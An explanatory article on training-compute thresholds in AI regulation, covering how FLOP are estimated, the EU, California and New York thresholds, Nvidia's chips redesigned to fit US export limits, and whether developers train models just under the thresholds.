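# How AI developers could get around training-compute thresholds, and what the law can do about it

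## What a compute threshold is and how it can be avoided

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which the law gives an AI model's developer extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. President Biden set the first one, at 10^26 operations, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes what happened next. The European Union adopted a threshold in its AI Act of June 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill containing another that September, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. US states have since passed laws with their own thresholds.

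Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Training computation is easier to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's inner workings, and it grows with cost, which keeps small firms out of the rules. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. Heim and Koessler still regard it as a crude proxy for capability and would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

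### Operations and the stages of training

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of work, which Pistillo and colleagues liken to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers use a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second, for speed. By Heim and Koessler's arithmetic, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

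All this work goes into setting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers do it in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning is the same process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use models to write training text, either for other models or for the same ones. This synthetic data generation uses computation without changing any parameters.

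Pre-training has traditionally used nearly all of the compute spent on training a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cited an estimate of about 20% for the later training stages of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most developers don't disclose how they divide compute between stages, so these figures are a poor guide to the newest models.

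The split matters because a count that covers only some stages can miss most of the work. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while learning from that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the learning would have recorded less than 1% of the total. (The AI Act's count is broader than that, and takes in synthetic data generation as well as fine-tuning.)

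### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first estimate starts from the model. Passing one token through it costs about 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. That makes 6 in all:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

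The second estimate starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips really deliver. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

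8,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take just under 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the developer kept going, training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 37 days in total, at 23.8 trillion tokens. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same cluster a year.

Both formulas give only estimates. The 6 in the first is an approximation that omits some of the computation needed for long texts, though Erben and colleagues found that it differed from a detailed calculation by only about 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. The second formula's result depends heavily on utilisation. The 8,000 chips running for 23 days could have performed anywhere from 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP (at 20% utilisation) to 9.4 × 10^24 (at 60%), and an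 outsider who knows only the size of the cluster cannot tell where in that range the true figure lies.

Erben and colleagues also compared the two methods across 23 published estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Near a threshold, that difference can matter: a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 by one method could come out at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission chose a looser rule, which lets providers use either method, or another, so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

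### The thresholds in force

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | more than 10^23 FLOP | An indication that the model is "general-purpose", if it also generates language, or images or video from text | Applies since August 2025; not legally binding |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that the model carries systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
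| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | Duties for developers of "frontier" models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | Duties for large developers of "frontier" models | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The state laws add definitions, and tests of company size, that the table leaves out.

The example model, at 6.3 × 10^24, is a general-purpose model in the EU and falls below every other line in the table.

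The Commission can rewrite its own guidelines, and it can move the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current threshold would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises reporting on an internal Commission note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But by April the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but it appears to have left the threshold unchanged.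 The main changes listed in The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

### Why a threshold creates a notch

A compute threshold is what tax economists call a "notch", a point where a small step triggers a sudden jump in obligations. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that the provider of a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the provider must also evaluate the model and attack it in tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The jump is bigger for a provider that releases its model under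 an open-source licence, because below the threshold it has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary, and it loses that exemption once the model carries systemic risk.

The model itself changes very little when it crosses the threshold. In the worked example, one day of training adds about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 3% of the EU threshold. The versions from the day before and the day after the crossing would be almost indistinguishable in use, and the difference in their training compute is smaller than the error in estimating either figure.

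A little algebra shows who has a reason to stay below. Call the threshold T and the cost of the extra duties F, counting staff, outside testers, delay and legal exposure. Let G(C) be what a developer expects to earn from a model trained with C FLOP, after paying for the training. If its preferred plan C\* lies above T, the developer does better to stop at T whenever

G(C\*) − G(T) < F

A developer planning a training run 5% over the threshold would probably give up little by stopping at it, so even modest legal duties could persuade it to do so. A developer planning a run ten times over the threshold would give up far more, and the duties would have to be extremely burdensome to change its plans. The incentive to stay under the threshold is therefore concentrated among developers whose models would otherwise have landed slightly above it.

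Two further EU provisions make the threshold less rigid. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, though its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Staying below the threshold removes the presumption of systemic risk and the automatic duty to notify, but the Commission may still designate a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

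### Avoidance, evasion and six routes

As in tax law, avoiding a compute threshold differs from evading it. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, while evasion means using concealment or false reporting to escape a rule that does apply. Suppose the developer in the example had planned to train on 25 trillion tokens, which would take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If it cuts the plan to 23 trillion tokens, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and it has avoided the threshold. If it trains on all 25 trillion but reports 23 trillion, it has evaded the threshold. Legislators can respond to avoidance by rewriting the rule. Evasion already breaks the rule, so the difficulty is detecting it.

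There are six routes by which a developer facing that 5% overshoot could try to stay nominally below the line:

- Smaller training: use fewer tokens or fewer parameters, and accept a slightly weaker model or make up the loss with better methods.
- Favourable counting: keep the training as planned, but choose the estimate that comes out lowest, or treat some stage as outside the count.
- Division: spread the work over several stages or companies, each of which counts only its own part.
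- Location: train, or sell, where the threshold has no force.
- Timing: release the model before the rules begin to apply. EU providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025, for example, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- False reporting: declare a number below the true one, or declare nothing.

Heim and Koessler consider training compute fairly robust against circumvention, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model, so the rule loses little by missing it. This is a good answer to smaller training runs, at least while methods don't improve. It is weaker once a developer can recover the lost capability with little extra compute, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The argument doesn't apply to the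 other five routes, because the developer still gets the model it wanted and changes only the compute count, the name on the work, the place, the date or the declaration.

Erben and colleagues are more worried. They argue that every definition of what counts gives developers a reason to build models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. This is a prediction about incentives. They saw no sign at the time that developers were commonly starting to hide compute by, for example, combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

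Avoidance is hardest to distinguish from evasion in favourable counting. The Commission's guidelines require an estimate to be accurate within 30% in the provider's "best judgement". A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may turn out to have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have estimated properly. But if its engineers had already logged 1.04 × 10^25 when it reported the lower figure, it has misreported. A regulator who had only the reported number could not tell the two cases apart.

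## Chips designed to fall under US export limits

The chip trade provides the clearest record of products designed to stay below a computing threshold. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful American AI chips to China, and US regulators have defined those chips by figures listed on any data sheet. Nvidia, the leading supplier, has twice redesigned its products for China to stay under the limits. The export limits apply to the speed of a single chip and the AI Act's to the total computation in a training run, but both create a notch.

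### The October 2022 rule

The first limits came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It had two tests:

- Interconnect speed: the chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, leaving aside ordinary memory.
- Processing performance: the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, comes to at least 4,800.

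A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, and the Bureau would normally refuse to grant one. The first test multiplies speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the Bureau had set both thresholds just low enough to cover it.

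Nvidia replaced the A100 with the A800 in China, and the newer H100 with the H800. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes the A800 and H800 as tailor-made workarounds for Chinese clients. Nvidia slowed the interconnect on both chips to 400 gigabytes per second but did not change the processing performance that matters for AI.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
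|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Exempt | Exempt |

The H800 had more than three times the processing performance specified in the rule, but it was still legal to export because the rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds.

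Nvidia had a lot to lose in China, which had accounted for as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024). The share dropped to a "mid-single-digit percentage" once the US government closed this gap.

### What the slower chips could still do

Interconnect speed matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Thousands of chips each do part of the arithmetic and constantly pass results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. Engineers can avoid some of that waiting by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

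The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, and described the work in a technical report in December 2024. It used 2,048 H800s. On each chip it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units to handle communication, and it arranged the training so that most of the data transfer happened during calculation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section gives:

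6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, or about 54 days on its cluster, which implies that each chip delivered roughly 35% of its 16-bit peak speed. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips ran further below their peak than this suggests.) The figures are DeepSeek's own and leave out its earlier research and test runs. The slower links didn't prevent the company from training a large and competitive model, but without a matching run on H100s, it is hard to say how much they slowed the training.

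The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached a similar view a year earlier. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips the 2022 limits did not cover had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those they did.

The 2022 controls also restricted the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, even if each chip was lawful to sell on its own. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an April 2025 Reuters report carried by Fidelity, a group alleges that DeepSeek's V3 cluster was "likely in breach" of that restriction. An exporter can check a chip's speed before shipping it but has much less control over how many chips the buyer later connects.

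### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau's 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its interconnect. The Bureau said in one reply to public comments that the test remains, but the list of controlled chips no longer contains it.

That alone would have left an easy way out. A manufacturer could sell smaller chips, each below 4,800, and let customers buy more of them. The Bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density:

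performance density = processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If it were cut into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density, because performance and area shrink together. The 2023 rule would cover all three, since it also requires a licence for a chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

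Cutting the A100 into four would put each piece at 1,248, below the 1,600 floor, but the customer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which adds cost and delay. A manufacturer also could not lower the density by attaching older silicon, because the area includes only processing circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors.

The Bureau put a buffer zone below these limits. It covered data-centre chips that the stricter limits didn't already cover and that had either a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could use an exception to the licence requirement for these chips if they notified the government before shipping to China.

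The Bureau also tightened the formula for calculating a chip's performance. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define an "operation", and the Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The new formula specifies what counts as an operation and uses the highest result if a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths. Nvidia had complied with the 2022 rule, and when another commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls, the Bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

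Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the new requirements covered the A800 and H800, the original A100 and H100, and even the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The requirements were due to take effect a month later. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia was trying to bring forward some 2024 deliveries before then when the government told it that the rules applied to several of its chips immediately.

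### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite compromise. It has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second interconnect as the H100 and faster memory, but only about 15% of the H100's processing performance. At its widely reported speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the bottom of the buffer zone at 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, under the 3.2 limit. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

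The H20's performance is too close to the limit to be a coincidence. For a chip of its size, about 814 square millimetres, 2,400 is the highest performance the 2023 rule allows without triggering either requirement, and the H20 falls just below that. Nvidia also had little reason to make such a chip for other markets. An analyst told Mobile World Live that the company would struggle to sell the H20 outside China because its performance was so limited.

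The H20 sold very well in China. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, or about 12% of its data-centre revenue. Those sales came before 9 April, when the government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need an export licence. Nvidia (2025) said in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. This brought back interconnect speed as a test, which the Bureau had dropped 18 months earlier. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

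The US government has since relied more on licences for individual buyers. It cleared the H20 for China again in mid-2025, and that December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the Bureau began reviewing applications for such chips case by case in January 2026, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States and a cap on volume. By May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but none had received any. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China in the quarter to October 2026, but announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping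 them. Beijing had been restricting imports, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington had tightened its export rules again the day before the announcement.

### How far the comparison with training goes

Nvidia's chips are unusually good evidence of bunching. Economists normally have to estimate how many products would have fallen just below a limit if it had not existed. Nvidia sold the unaltered chip in other countries, so anyone could compare the H800 with the H100 and see which specification had changed. Such a comparison is rarely possible for AI models. A developer that stops training at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't also release the larger model it would have trained without the threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the law, the budget or a shortage of data determined the model's size.

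Chip speeds are also easier to check than training compute. Nvidia has to advertise a chip's speed to sell it, and customers can measure whether the claim is true. The Bureau's formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. Buyers can use a model without knowing its training compute, which the developer may choose not to publish. False reporting is therefore much more feasible for a model developer than for a chip maker.

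Nvidia's incentives also differed from those of AI developers. Exceeding the export limit usually meant losing the sale, and selling chips under the limit recovered some of that revenue. Its Chinese customers couldn't legally import anything much better, so even a chip with 15% of the H100's performance was worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. A developer that crosses the EU threshold, however, can still sell its model in Europe, and one that cut its training compute by 85% to escape the extra duties would have to compete with rivals' full-sized models. So the H20 is poor evidence that developers planning runs far above a threshold would shrink them to fit under it.

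Customers could also make up for weak chips by buying more. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, so matching the 8,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would take about 53,000 H20s, which is expensive but possible. Customers can't make up for a model's lack of training compute by buying more copies of it.

The H800 is a closer parallel to what an AI developer might do. Nvidia gave up something its customers could work around and kept what they wanted most. A developer could try the same by moving work from a part of training that the law counts to one it doesn't, with little loss in the finished model. The H800 also shows the danger of a rule that applies only to products that meet two tests, since a company can avoid the rule by failing whichever test it loses less by failing. Some duties in US state laws likewise depend on both compute and company size.

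Splitting is a problem for both chip and training thresholds, but it is simpler to solve for training, at least on paper. The Bureau needed a density measure because it regulates separate chips that customers later combine. For training, regulators can add up the compute used in each stage. Three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP make 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as long as the law treats them as parts of the same model.

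With the H20 licence requirement, the US government singled out a chip that complied with its published limits. Under the AI Act, the Commission can similarly designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk. Such powers make it less attractive to design a product to stay just under a limit, because the company can't be sure that doing so will work. The H20 requirement cost Nvidia $4.5 billion. A model developer would usually lose less, because designation would impose the duties it had tried to avoid but wouldn't close the European market to it.

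## Whether developers train models just under the threshold

A model developer can stay under a compute threshold by making a weaker product, much as Nvidia did with the export limits. How much the developer gives up depends on how far over the threshold it had planned to go.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 17% to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer that planned a run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok-3, would have to cut its compute by 98%.

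Scaling laws give a rough idea of what this would do to the models. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's performance from its training compute. One of the best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and predicts a model's error when it guesses the next token. Some of that error is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. If the developer divides its compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, the rest of the error shrinks in proportion to:

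C^(−0.154)

For the first developer, avoidable error rises by a factor of 1.2^0.154, or about 3%. For the second, the factor is 46^0.154, a rise of about 80%. Both figures require extrapolating the formula a long way, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained no model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A model's error at predicting tokens is also only loosely related to what it can do for a user.

These losses are easier to interpret when measured in time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, the first developer could make up its loss in six weeks to four months. The second would need 2.3 to 6.5 years, and its rivals would be using the same improvements in the meantime.

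| | Planned 1.2 × 10^25 | Planned 4.6 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute given up | 17% | 98% |
| Rise in avoidable error | about 3% | about 80% |
| Time to make up the loss | 6 weeks to 4 months | 2.3 to 6.5 years |
| Computing cost saved | about $1.4 million | about $315 million |

The last row uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. They call their assumed rental price optimistic, and their estimate excludes the costs of staff and experiments.

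Published estimates of what the extra EU duties cost are hard to find, but we can work out how much they would have to cost for a cut in training compute to pay off. Suppose a developer that falls behind by a few months loses that many months of income from the model. If the model in the first column earns $2 million a month, the cut loses the developer between $2.6 million and $7.4 million and saves $1.4 million in computing. The cut therefore pays off only if the duties would have cost more than the difference, $1.2 million to $6 million. That seems possible for a small company that has to hire evaluators and improve its security. If the model earns $50 million a month, the duties would have to cost between $64 million and $185 million, which is hard to imagine. A developer with that much income would also be unlikely to stop at 1.2 × 10^25 unless it had run out of chips or data.

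Much of the cost of compliance also comes with the first model a company trains above the threshold. A company that already has evaluators, outside testers and a procedure for reporting incidents can use them again, so it saves little by keeping one more model below the threshold. A company that has never crossed the threshold can postpone the whole expense by staying below it.

The first developer may not be able to postpone crossing the threshold for long. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the developer kept up with that pace, its next model would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and staying under the threshold would mean giving up 79% of that compute. The developers most likely to gain from staying under are therefore small companies that are about to cross for the first time, by a modest margin, and have no plans to scale up quickly, rather than leading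 developers, which crossed years ago.

### The dispute over gaming

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent and contrast them with thresholds based on test scores. They argue that a developer might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but it "cannot simply decide to use less compute" and keep the same capabilities. They accept that better algorithms will let later developers do more with less compute, but they regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention, and think regulators should handle it by updating the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut its compute.

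The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the language-model developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute. Hooker concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker mainly objects to compute as a measure of risk, but the objection also undermines the case that thresholds are hard to get around. If a developer can cut compute without cutting risk, it can avoid the rule and still release the kind of model the rule was meant to cover.

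Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. They cite Hooker on compute being a crude proxy, and so want it used only as a first filter, with capability tests determining what the developer must do next. The two sides differ less in their recommendations than in their conclusions. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy paper based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP and additional ways of selecting models. Heim and Koessler also favour updating thresholds and combining them with other measures.

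Other critics describe more specific ways to get a capable model from less compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of using a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but takes less than 10^25 FLOP. Whether this avoids the AI Act's stricter rules depends partly on whether the teacher's compute counts, and Fenwick notes that the EU can also classify models by other criteria. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is more concerned about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their ability comes from further training after pre-training and from computation during use, so a threshold designed around ever larger pre-training runs may miss it.

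Some evidence suggests that a developer can recover lost capability with little extra compute, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning raised its accuracy on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% and used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Erben and colleagues caution that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects.

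How convincing each side is depends on how much compute the developer would have to give up. Heim and Koessler are clearly right about the developer giving up 98%, because no known shortcut makes up for a 46-fold reduction across the board. The developer giving up 17% could probably recover the loss with one good improvement in method. The law would then miss very little, because the developer's model would be almost the same as the one it had planned, and any fixed threshold leaves out some models that closely resemble those above it. The cases in between are harder. A developer that had planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up 80%, but a new technique that made its compute five times as effective would let it produce a model as good as the one it first planned without crossing the threshold.

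A threshold could also influence which techniques developers work on. Erben and colleagues warn of "selective pressure" towards methods that use little compute, at the expense of methods that use a lot now but might prove valuable later. Their example is model merging, in which a developer combines separately trained models into one. If two models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and their compute is added together under the law, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU threshold, but it won't be twice as capable as either model. Some companies already routinely merge parallel training branches. A developer near the threshold might stop doing so for legal reasons, even if merging improved the model at little risk. Further from the threshold, the law adds little pressure because the cost of computing already gives every developer a reason to be efficient.

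### How to test for bunching

Economists look for avoidance by counting cases on either side of a threshold. In the UK, for example, a business must register for value-added tax once its annual sales pass £90,000. To see whether businesses hold back their sales to avoid registering, an economist would count the businesses in narrow bands of sales, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from £90,000, and use the curve to predict how many businesses should fall near the threshold. If businesses are avoiding registration, there will be more of them than predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above it, where the extra ones would otherwise have been.

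The same test could work for AI models, with bands of training compute instead of sales, but it would be less reliable because there are many thousands of businesses and very few large models. Suppose the curve predicts 4 models between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and a researcher finds 7. That is 75% more than expected, but if models fall into the band independently of one another, chance alone would produce 7 or more about 11% of the time. The researcher would have to find at least 9 for that probability to fall below 5%, the usual cutoff. Even if avoidance had doubled the average from 4 to 8, the count would reach 9 only about 40% of the time, so the test would usually miss the effect.

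The prediction of 4 would be uncertain. It could be based on Epoch AI's projection of how many models will exceed various amounts of compute. Epoch took the distribution of training runs from 2010 to 2024, measured each run against the largest of its time and scaled the pattern up to future years. It did not try to account for the effect of regulation, so the projection shows roughly what to expect if thresholds don't change what developers do. But the shape of the distribution varies a great deal between years, and the choice of year can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Finding 7 or more models would be unremarkable if the right prediction were 8, but strong evidence of bunching if it were 2, since the probability of finding that many by chance would then be about 1 in 200.

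Bunching just under the threshold would also be hard to detect because estimates of each model's training compute are imprecise. Epoch AI labels its estimates by reliability, and even those in the best category are accurate only to within a factor of three. Suppose ten developers all stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch's estimates fell within that factor nine times out of ten. On average, about five of the ten estimates would land above the 10^25 threshold, three below 7 × 10^24, and only two in between, which would look like an ordinary scatter of models.

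Estimates based on a model's test scores are another source of error. When a developer gives too few details to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark results. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is inside the suspicious band, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

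### The models nearest the threshold

Epoch AI's published list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only nine have an estimate that Epoch calls high-precision, and eight have no figure at all. The other 25, including those nine, are distributed as follows:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra |
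| 1.3 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 0 | |
| 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 | GPT-4, Mistral Large 2, Doubao-pro |
| 3.0 to 5.2 × 10^25 | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Grok-2 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 and above | 3 | GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |

The first row contains six models. If developers were trimming their runs to fit under the EU threshold, it should be nearly empty, because those models would have been the easiest to trim. If the 22 models in the first four rows were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only three or four would fall in the first. These counts are evidence against avoidance being common, but they are too small and uncertain to prove that nobody avoided the threshold, and many of the developers chose their models' size before the rules were final.

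The test also needs a count of models just below the threshold, which Epoch's list doesn't provide. Epoch lists 33 models above 10^25 and mentions 22 more that are probably below it, but it can't rule out that they are above. A researcher could find bunching or no bunching depending on how they classified those 22.

The American start-up Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act's presumption applies only to models that took more than that. This is weak evidence that Inflection was avoiding the presumption, because it announced the model in November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act, and the figure is probably rounded. The estimate for its successor, Inflection-2.5, depends heavily on the estimator's assumptions. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's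 estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. But Epoch recorded Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, because it performed better than Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed it had taken at least as much compute.

Mistral, the leading French developer, is a better test because its home market is the EU. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the cost of training and a cloud provider's prices. Mistral could have stayed below the threshold by using about 10% less compute. It released the model's successor, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024, the month after the EU adopted the AI Act. Epoch estimates that this model took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral would probably not have nearly doubled its compute at that point if it had been intent on avoiding the threshold.

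The Chinese models also show little sign of avoidance. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Zhipu used about 1.2 × 10^25 for GLM-4 and 3.6 × 10^25 for GLM-4-Plus, and ByteDance used about 2.5 × 10^25 for Doubao-pro. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 79% of the threshold, is the most likely case of a model kept under it, but it took more than twice as much compute as its predecessor, Qwen-2, which looks more like scaling up than holding back.

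A shortage of chips explains the size of DeepSeek's V3 better than legal avoidance does, because V3's training compute, at about a third of the threshold, is too far below it. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s took 54 days to pre-train V3, so they would have needed about 164 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a small cluster has to choose between a smaller model now and a larger one that may be out of date when it is finished. Budgets impose a similar limit on start-ups everywhere.

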